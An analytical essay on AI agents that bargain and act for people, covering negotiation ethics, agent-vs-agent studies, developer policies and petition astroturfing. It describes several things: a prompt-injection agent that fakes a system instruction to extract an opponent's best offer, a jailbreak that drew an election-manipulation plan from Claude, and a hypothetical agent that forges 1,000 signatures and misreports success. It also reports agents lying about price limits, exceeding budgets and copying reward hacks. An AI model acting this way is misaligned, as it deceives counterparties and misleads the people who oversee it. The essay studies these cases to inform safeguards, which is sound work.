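Inventing a competing offer is hard to defend. The State Bar of Arizona's *ER 4.1 Truthfulness in Statements to Others* says that a specific, verifiable false claim, such as a misstated cost, goes beyond permissible posturing.

The standards differ on whether a negotiator may state a false limit. The comment allows it because of "generally accepted conventions in negotiation", but *A reminder about ethics in negotiations* criticizes the comment for not specifying what these conventions are or whether both sides have to share them. Two lawyers know that "my client will not go above 80" may be posturing, but someone selling a heater may never have haggled with software and may take the statement literally. The lawyers' excuse for bluffing is therefore weakest when an agent bargains with an ordinary person.

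Even the strict standard leaves gaps. If the agent says "my client has seen one for 70" without mentioning that that one was broken, the statement is true but the seller is left with a false belief. A good standard would also cover true statements meant to mislead.

### What honesty costs the buyer

Suppose the agent makes one purchase for each of ten customers, who would each pay up to $100. Nine of the sellers would accept as little as $60, and the tenth would accept no less than $90. If the agent is honest and splits the difference with each seller, nine customers pay $80 and one pays $95. Together they pay $185 less than the most they would have paid.

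Now suppose the agent always claims a limit of $80. Nine sellers believe it and settle for $75, and those customers gain $225. The tenth seller walks away from a deal that would have suited both sides. On average, bluffing has earned each customer $4 and cost each seller $5.

A customer could fairly complain about losing that $4. She can legally hire a lawyer who bluffs, and if the seller is a company whose own agent bluffs, her agent's honesty mostly benefits the company.

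In practice, lying may gain less than this. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) had 13 AI models negotiate against one another in exercises from business school courses, and used another model to count the lies. Grok 4 lied at a rate of about 11% and Gemini 3 Pro at about 40%. Lying more than the other side was associated with better results, but even the difference between never lying and always lying was worth only about 3 percentage points of the available gains, or $1.29 in the heater bargain.

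*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) found no benefit from dishonesty in simulations where five models each bargained with copies of themselves over cheap goods such as rice and soap. When the seller knew both sides' price limits and the buyer knew only a range for the seller's, sellers made misleading claims about their own limits, but buyers still took 58–70% of the gains from trade. The buyers opened with tough offers because they didn't know the sellers' exact limits, and the sellers conceded.

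Honest agents seem to give up little profit today, partly because most models aren't very good at profiting from lies. Training can change this. When the same researchers trained a small model to maximize its profit, it got better prices and became less honest, though deception wasn't part of its reward. One version, trained as a seller, pushed the average price above what the buyer could pay without a loss. *EvoEmo* (2025) likewise describes how optimizing a seller's agent for price alone can favor a lie about "another interested buyer".

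### The same bluff a million times

A trader who bluffs harms the people he meets, and they can warn others. An agent that used the bluff above in a million purchases would cost sellers $5 million, gain buyers $4 million, and ruin 100,000 deals that both sides wanted. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) makes a similar point about companies that automate their purchasing, whose gains and systematic errors both grow with the number of transactions.

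Lying about a price limit works because the other side reasons from the lie. In one conversation from *Who Should Know What?* (2026), a Claude Sonnet 5 seller whose cost was 22.4 said that 25 was below its cost. The buyer, a GPT-5.1 agent, concluded that the seller's cost was probably somewhat above 25. Once sellers learn that agents routinely lie about their limits, they will stop believing buyers who truthfully say they have only $80.

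People who haggle every week will learn that agents bluff long before someone who sells one heater in ten years, and that person will lose money by believing a bluff. This weakens the argument that bluffing deceives nobody if everyone knows agents do it.

Scale could also make honesty more valuable. If a million sellers have found that an agent never lies about limits, they will believe it when it says $80 is all its client has. A single human buyer can rarely earn that trust. But if the agent states low limits and keeps quiet about high ones, sellers will work out that silence means the client has more to spend. To protect its richer clients, the agent would have to refuse to discuss anyone's limit, so its poorer clients would lose the benefit of being believed.

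### Warm agents and ruthless ones

Most of the evidence on which tactics work comes from agents bargaining with each other. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest test, a competition in which 253 people wrote instructions for negotiating agents. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and each bargained with every other over a chair, a lease and a job offer. The first version of the paper covers about 120,000 negotiations, and the published version more than 180,000.

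The researchers had another model score each set of instructions for warmth and dominance. Warm agents did better overall in the lease and job negotiations because they reached deals more often, although they took a smaller share of the deals they reached. Dominant agents took a larger share. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) reports that an agent called "The Art of the Deal", told to use ruthless tactics, did badly because others kept walking away. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, says in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives and can't easily leave.

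Two of the successful agents would be troubling opponents for a person. One of them, "Inject+Voss", sent a fake system instruction asking the other agent to list its offers, including its best and final one, and promised that the answers "will not be visible to me". It claimed more value than any other agent, but ranked in the bottom 4% for how its counterparts rated the experience. Whoever the other agent represents bears any loss from this trick, even though it exploits software.

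"Therapist 2.0" had instructions to build rapport as a therapist would, then use what it learned to get "every drop of value". It might not need to say anything false. It might ask the heater's seller sympathetic questions, learn that she needs cash by Friday, and then offer $62. An agent can be friendly to a seller without encouraging her to confide things it plans to use against her.

### When one side has the better agent

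People can also get a worse deal because their agent is weaker than the other side's. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models haggle over 50 real products, including electronics, vehicles and houses, with five budgets for each. They compared deals between two copies of a strong model, DeepSeek-R1, with deals in which one side used a weaker model. Buyers using a weaker model paid 1–2% more, and sellers using one received 7–14% less. The average payment was more than $1.4 million, so houses dominate these percentages, which may not hold for cheaper products such as heaters.

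Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested the same question with real people and their belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each employee got an agent with a $100 budget. The agents then traded on the company's Slack without consulting anyone. In the market whose deals were honored, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods in person.

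Anthropic ran this market four times. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, which are large differences when the median price was $12. One broken bicycle sold for $65 through Opus and $38 through Haiku, with the same buyer and seller.

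The people with weaker agents did not seem to notice. Participants rated the fairness of Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 is even. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. Coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. The participants were volunteers trading cheap items with colleagues, and people might look harder at a deal for a car or a salary, but someone who sells a single item still can't see what a better agent would have got for it.

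Anthropic found that instructions mattered less than the model. People who told their agents to bargain aggressively did no better once Anthropic adjusted for their higher asking prices. But other research suggests instructions can matter a good deal. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) summarizes an experiment by Imas and colleagues in which people wrote prompts for negotiating agents, and the results varied more than when people negotiated for themselves.

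### How people bargain with an AI

A person without an agent may be at a disadvantage too. Zhu, Cui and colleagues had business students sell a property to an agent running GPT-5. The students had just taken a negotiation course, which most people selling a heater have not, but the agent still took 60.3% of the gains on average. In the heater bargain, that would mean a price of about $76. After extra coaching, which most sellers also lack, the students took 53.8% in a job negotiation with several issues to trade off, too close to half to count as a win.

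People bargain harder when they know they face an AI. Fu and colleagues had 78 students at the University of Osaka take turns proposing how to split 100 points. The students' opening offers averaged 41.7 points to another person and 38.2 to an agent running GPT-5.4. They accepted 86.0% of the agent's offers of less than half, and 97.6% when the agent's earnings might go to another participant.

Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, isolated the effect of being labelled as AI. They put 2,234 people in groups of three to divide 12 points, and any two players could make a deal without the third. Every player was human, but the screen described some as AI. In mixed groups, players with the AI label earned about 18% less than the others, mostly because they got worse terms in the deals they joined. It made no clear difference whether the instructions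 described the AI as independent or as acting for a human.

An undisclosed agent would presumably escape this penalty, so its principal has a reason to hide that it's an agent. But the seller has a stronger claim to know, because the agent doesn't get tired, keeps every message and may be bargaining with 50 other people. If she knows she's dealing with an agent, she can take her time, ask a friend or use an agent herself. EU law also generally requires the disclosure.

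In *Project Deal*, one agent explained a late reply by saying that life had been busy since it moved into a new place. The agent gained nothing from the lie, and Anthropic suspects that the model had slipped into playing a human. An agent that discloses what it is at the start should also avoid making up a human life later.

### Who can say yes

The seller also needs to know whether the agent can commit the resident to a price. If the agent agrees to $70 and the resident then refuses, the seller may already have turned away another buyer.

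Agents sometimes exceed their authority. In tests by Zhu, Sun and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, went over its budget in about 12% of cases, and GPT-4.1 in about 2%. Suppose the resident's agent agrees to $110. The seller could not have known about the $100 limit, so the resident, who chose the agent and let it make deals, should normally bear the loss. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which allows software to form a contract with a person even if nobody reviewed the terms. Anthropic's claim that legal frameworks for agents that transact for people "simply don't exist yet" is therefore too strong for the US, though the Act does little to settle what happens when an agent ignores its instructions.

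Limited authority also lets the resident be firm honestly. She can tell the agent not to go above $80 without asking her, and the agent can then truthfully say, "I can't go above 80 without checking with my client." If the seller won't take less than $90, the agent can ask her and keep the deal open, whereas bluffing that $80 was final would have ended it.

Keeping the $100 from the agent also ensures that the agent can't reveal it. Zhu, Sun and colleagues found that many buyers' agents revealed their budgets despite instructions not to, and that some then paid more than the list price. Agents with large budgets also bargained less hard, and average discounts differed by nearly 9 percentage points between budget levels.

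A dishonest negotiator can abuse limited authority by agreeing to a price, then coming back to say that the buyer wants another $5 off. The agent should state the limits of its authority before the seller makes any concessions. Its first message could say: "I'm an AI bargaining for a buyer. She has to approve any price above $80. You can reach her at this address." The seller can use the address if the agent misreads a message, stops replying or agrees to something absurd. Asking for approval also protects the buyer. In *Project Deal*, where nobody approved purchases, an agent bought one man a snowboard identical to one he already owned.

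### Patience, memory and many conversations at once

In a classic model by the economist Ariel Rubinstein, two sides take turns making offers, a deal loses value for both with each round of delay, and the more patient side gets more. Suppose each round leaves the deal worth a fraction *a* of its previous value to the buyer and a fraction *b* to the seller. If the buyer makes the first offer, the buyer gets (1 − *b*)/(1 − *ab*) of the gains. When both sides lose 10% per round, that is 53%, for a price of about $79. If the buyer loses only 1% per round, because an agent does the haggling and it takes none of the resident's time, the buyer gets 92% and the price falls to about $63.

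Real people don't give way that easily. In the Osaka experiment, the same kind of calculation predicted an opening offer of 16 points, but almost nobody offered so little. An agent can still wear a seller down by sending 40 messages in an evening. Zhu, Sun and colleagues saw buyers' agents keep pushing for a lower price after the seller had stated a firm minimum. When a person says an offer is final, the agent should accept it, leave, or ask its principal what to do.

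An agent should show similar restraint in using its memory. If the seller offered free delivery on Monday and has forgotten by Thursday, the agent can hold her to it, but it should be just as quick to remind her that the resident promised to pay in cash. Before closing, it should send her all the terms in one message. A company whose agents have bargained with her for many buyers may also have learned that she accepts $60. The company should keep what it learns in one customer's negotiation out of the next, and if it also represents the seller, it should tell both sides that it represents them both.

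An agent that can talk to 50 sellers at once doesn't need to invent a rival offer, because it can find a real one and quote it. But if each seller spends ten minutes replying, together they spend more than eight hours so that one buyer can save a few dollars. The agent should approach a handful of sellers at a time, and tell them it is talking to others before it asks anyone to hold an item. Once it has a deal, it should tell the other sellers immediately.

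## Who makes agents keep to these norms, and do they comply?

Suppose the resident helps run a neighborhood group that has started a petition on her city's website against the heater fee. It has 9,000 signatures and needs 10,000 by Friday to get a hearing. She gives her agent the group's mailing list, which includes 1,000 people who haven't signed, and tells it, "Get us to 10,000 by Friday." She expects it to write to them, but it fills in the petition form in each person's name and reports that the petition has reached its goal.

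All 1,000 signatures are false, because joining a mailing list doesn't mean agreeing to sign a petition. Nobody intended this, but the model's developer, the company that built the agent, the resident and the petition site could each have prevented it.

### What each party can see and stop

| Party | What it can see | What it can do | What it can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The agent's requests, if the model runs on its servers | Train the model to check for consent; suspend accounts | Whether the 1,000 people agreed; anything at all, if someone runs a downloaded copy |
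| Agent company | The instruction, the mailing list and every form | Require approval before the first signature; cap the number of forms | Whether the people agreed offline |
| Resident | Her instruction and whatever the agent shows her | Give clearer instructions; stop the agent; withdraw the signatures | What the agent does while she is away |
| Petition site | 1,000 signatures, their timing and where they came from | Hold each signature until the signer confirms it | The instruction behind them |

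The agent company is in the best position to notice the mistake early, because it can see both the vague instruction and the first form. One question to the resident would have been enough. But Staufer and colleagues' AI Agent Index, which documents 30 widely used agents, suggests that many would not ask. It found that browser agents tend to require approval only for high-risk steps such as logging in and paying, and signing a petition is neither. Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet gave users no way to step in once a task had begun. Twenty of the 30 agents had a documented way to pause or stop them, though on some business platforms the only option was to stop every agent at once.

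Model developers have the widest reach because almost all the agents in the index run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. A change in how those three companies train their models could affect most of the market. But the companies cannot foresee every tool and mailing list that a customer will connect to an agent, and the customer cannot inspect the model. Staufer and colleagues warn that nobody may be clearly responsible when control is divided this way.

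Several imperfect checks can together stop most attempts. Suppose the model refuses 90% of tasks like this one, the agent company's software catches 80% of the rest, and the site's confirmation emails stop 95% of what remains. Then only one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. But if the agent company uses the same model to run its check, that check may miss everything the model missed, and five attempts in 1,000 would succeed. The site's emails are especially valuable because they don't depend on an AI model's judgment.

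### When nobody intended the result

The resident should undo the damage, whoever was most at fault. She chose the agent and gave it the list, so she should tell the site to remove the signatures and tell the 1,000 people what happened. If she noticed the mistake and kept quiet until after the hearing, she would become responsible for a deception she hadn't planned. The operator whose agent attacked a matplotlib maintainer was in a similar position, because they left the agent running for six days afterward.

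The agent company deserves more of the blame for the mistake itself. Suppose 10,000 customers a year give instructions like hers and the agent misreads 1% of them. Each of the 100 affected customers was careless once, but the company sold a product that corrupts 100 petitions, and only the company can fix it for everyone. The developer is more at fault if the company told the model never to sign for anyone without consent and the model did it anyway. The site was deceived, but it also chose to let unconfirmed names trigger a hearing.

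The law may not apply to any of them. California's new ban on faking a person's participation covers only people who act knowingly, and perhaps none of them did.

Deciding who is responsible requires a record of what the user asked for and what the agent did. Staufer and colleagues found that 10 of the 30 agents provide detailed traces of their actions. Twelve offer no usage monitoring, or only tell users when they have reached a usage limit. Without a record, a campaign consultant who ordered fake signatures could blame the agent, and a resident who never wanted them could not prove that the agent acted without being asked.

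### OpenAI's rules

Developers publish rules for customers and separate rules for how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, forbid customers to use its services for "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation" or for political campaigning or lobbying. The 1,000 signatures look like impersonation, and customers who break the rules can lose access.

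OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* describes a campaigning ban that covers large-scale messaging for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, including fake voter letters, fake comments and other astroturfing. The ban applies to every user, not only official campaigns. It also covers messages tailored to the voters who receive them, even if a person reviews each one. Users may still have the model draft a speech that a person will deliver.

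A petition to a city council concerns no candidate, party or ballot measure. It might count as lobbying, which OpenAI bans in a policy that doesn't define the term. An honest version of the resident's request, in which the agent emails 1,000 real members and asks them to sign, is therefore hard to classify. OpenAI also gives no number at which messaging becomes large-scale, so it's unclear whether an agent may file five comments or 500.

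The usage policies require human review before an agent automates high-stakes submissions in areas such as housing, insurance and essential government services. The requirement applies when the step materially affects a person's rights, safety or other important interests. An application for housing aid would clearly qualify. A petition signature probably would not, because it hardly affects the signer, though 1,000 signatures could affect the whole city. The rule is therefore a good safeguard for individuals but does little to protect the count in a public process such as a petition.

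On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, around five values. Models should be faithful to what people intend, minimize harm, be honest and open, support people's ability to make their own choices, and act with care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. That judgment would help with the petition, because "get us to 10,000" plainly didn't mean "sign for people who haven't agreed".

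The same skill could also lead an agent to act on a guess about what its user would want politically. A passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) tells the model not to treat its prediction of what a user might eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made". An earlier version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), says, for example, that the model may advise a user who is having trouble with a peer but must never message the peer on its own initiative. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that benefiting humanity is the company's goal and not one its models should pursue autonomously. Under these rules, an agent that finds an error in the heater proposal should tell the resident and leave the filing to her.

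These are general limits on initiative, and none specifically addresses dockets or petitions. The closest is a commitment in the October 2025 version not to allow OpenAI's models to be used for "eroding participation in civic processes". Mowshowitz reports that this and the other red lines are unchanged. But the commitment covers which uses OpenAI will allow, and it includes no instructions for an agent handling a petition form.

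The Spec also covers people who are not the user. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected and following relevant social norms. Under the October 2025 version, the model was supposed to prefer actions that cause little disruption to users and non-users. Users could not override this guidance on side effects because it was at the root level. Mowshowitz notes that the new version moves it to the user level, which lets users override it.

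Mowshowitz regrets the change but reports that, according to Claude Opus, it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do. Other firm limits still apply, so a user can't use the change to authorize fraud. But she might be able to tell her agent to ignore the trouble it causes a city clerk, and she should not be able to waive a duty that exists to protect the clerk.

### Anthropic's rules

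Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Claude may use another name and personality if a business asks it to, but it must never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely wants to know. A user can still set up a game in which Claude plays a human, since that user isn't deceived. OpenAI's usage policies have no such explicit rule and rely on their general ban on deceit. Either approach would help someone selling a heater more than it would help the petition site, because the site never asks whether it is dealing with an AI.

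The constitution also tells Claude not to harm or deceive third parties on behalf of the people it works for. That would rule out signing for the 1,000 members, even if the resident had asked. The constitution distinguishes avoiding harm from stepping in unasked to prevent it, and puts many limits on stepping in. Like OpenAI's rules, these limits favor telling the resident about an error over filing a correction.

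Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 comes closer to addressing flooded dockets. It prohibits automated messages sent at scale to public officials or voters that conceal their artificial origin, as well as networks of fake accounts that simulate grassroots support. The first ban doesn't seem to cover a flood of comments openly labeled as automated, and this policy also gives no number for "at scale".

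The largest gap in both companies' rules concerns cases where many customers each make a modest request. If 100,000 residents each have an agent file one honest comment, no customer has sent spam, but the regulator still has thousands of hours of reading to do. The constitution states that copies of a model tend to make the same choices, so their mistakes can compound, but it doesn't limit comments on that basis. A developer could see the surge across all its customers and offer them a joint comment, which no single customer's agent could arrange.

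### What deployed agents document

Published rules describe what companies want. OpenAI concedes that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports. The Agent Index gives some idea of how products built on these models present themselves to websites:

| Practice | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI | 21 |
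| Publish a stable browser identifier and internet addresses that sites can check | 7 |
| Sign their requests cryptographically | 1 |
| State that their crawlers respect robots.txt | 6 |
| Have no clear public statement on robots.txt, CAPTCHAs or how they access websites | 16 |

Robots.txt is a file that lists which pages of a website automated visitors should leave alone. Its designers intended it for crawlers that copy pages for search engines, so it is a poor guide to whether an agent may sign a petition. Some companies argue that it doesn't apply to agents working for a user. Perplexity, for example, compares its assistant to a human one. Browser Use advertises that its agent can get past anti-bot systems and browse "like a human". Such an agent would be hard for a petition site to recognize.

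Disclosure can also fail when one company relies on another to do it. Staufer and colleagues found that platforms for building business agents generally leave it to their customers to tell people that they are dealing with an AI. Those customers may not know about that duty, or may prefer not to tell people.

The index is based on documents, and its researchers did not test the agents, so an agent with no published policy might still identify itself when it writes to someone. Only four of the 30 agents' developers sent substantive corrections. The information dates from the end of 2025, before the EU's disclosure duties began to apply, so some of these practices have probably changed.

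### Do models refuse to astroturf?

Few studies directly test how models respond to requests for fake comments or signatures. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models from six developers against the developers' published rules. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed Anthropic's constitution 84% of the time on average, and GPT-4.1 scored 79% on OpenAI's rules. GPT-4.1 did worse on some important rules, including its rule against political manipulation. The two averages measure compliance with different documents, so they don't show which model was less willing to astroturf. Both models are now well out of date.

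A more recent test shows that a model can refuse at first and later comply. *Claude will tell you how to manipulate an election* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a long conversation in which Claude Opus 4.6 eventually produced a plan for using thousands of fake accounts to discourage Americans from voting. One conversation can't show how often this happens, and Anthropic has since released newer models, but the case shows that a petition site can't rely on the model's developer to stop a persistent user.

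Refusals also depend on the information the model has. The Zurich researchers who posted AI comments on Reddit falsely told their model that the users had consented. The resident's agent could make a similar error without being given false information, by treating a mailing list as a list of supporters. Training a model to refuse more often would not necessarily help, because it might then refuse a group whose members had agreed.

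A useful test would give an agent 100 petition tasks with clear evidence of consent and 100 without it. An agent that refused all 200 would stop every false signature but also fail every honest group, so the test should report both false signatures and wrongful refusals. It should also record how often the agent asks for evidence before deciding, and what it does when a deadline is close, since the resident's agent went wrong while trying to meet one.

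### Cheating that spreads between agents

Most tests examine one agent at a time, but a campaign may run dozens of agents that share their work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on whether agents in such teams copy one another's cheating. The experiments used 20,111 agents running on six commercial models.

The agents had to solve programming problems. One test of their code was faulty, and they could pass it only by using a trick their instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault. In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' submissions, each labeled accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

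Rejecting the cheat only partly deterred other agents. When an AI reviewer checked the code, it approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw those cheats still cheated. In another experiment, a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. Vaid suggests that agents treat an accepted cheat as permission and also learn the method from it. In this account, a rejection removes the permission, but agents can still see how the cheat works.

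Warnings worked better, especially when they came early. A message from an honest agent that named the faulty test and the rule reduced the number of agents that cheated from 54 of 84 to 18. But when a cheat was already labeled as accepted in the record, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label.

Vaid also linked 256 agents in networks where each could see the work of six neighbors. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The cheating did not carry over to a second problem in those networks, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a different experiment, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 39% of fresh agents given only the earlier agent's notes. The rate was 32% when the first problem had come with an empty record.

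The models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cautions that the ranking may depend on the setting, because another study found that an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should not go along with other agents that drift toward deception, but the experiments can't show whether that instruction caused the difference.

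These results are most relevant to a consultant whose 50 agents share a log. If one agent signs for a stranger and the log records it as a success, the others might do the same even though their instructions forbid it. The consultant should delete the record of the false signature, not just mark it as a mistake, and restart the agents that saw it.

They say less about agents that meet in a public forum. Agents with different owners seldom see one another's logs, and a petition page usually shows only the total, not how each signature was added. On a docket, though, a visiting agent can read hundreds of posted comments, including obvious fakes. An agency could move comments that people have disowned to a separate archive, where anyone could still search for their own name.

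The experiments also concerned code, and developers may train models much harder against false signatures, which misrepresent real people, than against passing faulty tests, which harms nobody directly. In most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat, so the 94% doesn't estimate how often agents cheat in ordinary use. The safest conclusion is that an agent that behaves well alone may behave badly in a team, and that developers should test it in both settings.

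### The warning about AI swarms

In *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy*, published in *Science* in January 2026, Schroeder and colleagues warn that one operator could soon deliberately coordinate thousands of AI accounts with lasting identities and memories. The accounts could join communities, adapt to how people respond, and make a fringe opinion look like a consensus. They would be harder to find than older bots, which repeated themselves, because each account would write differently while pursuing the same goal.

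The AI comments on r/changemyview and the large numbers of agents on Moltbook suggest that much of this is already technically possible. But a small research team checked each of the Reddit comments, and Moltbook's agents mostly talked to each other. None of the best-documented floods of public comments clearly involved AI agents.

Covert campaigns use AI. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, describes two influence operations, one Russian and one Iranian, that used invented journalists and a think tank to spread geopolitical messages. The Iranian operation also posted comments in bulk. Fake journalists and front organizations are old methods that AI makes cheaper. Neither case is good evidence that thousands of accounts are organizing themselves.

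That record is biased toward campaigns that somebody caught. OpenAI can look for misuse of its own services, but not for an operator running a downloaded model on private computers. A swarm like the one Schroeder and colleagues describe would also leave fewer of the repeated phrases that investigators have relied on. The lack of a confirmed case is therefore only weak reassurance, though it is a reason not to assume that a sudden wave of objections comes from a swarm.

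Schroeder and colleagues recommend watching for coordinated behavior, testing defenses in simulations and finding ways to prove that users are human. Forums where people argue under pseudonyms may need all three, because one persuasive fake account can do damage there just by posting. The petition site has a simpler task, because it could count a signature only after the named person confirms it. It would then reject the resident's 1,000 mistaken signatures without having to know whether they came from a swarm, a campaign worker or a badly designed agent.
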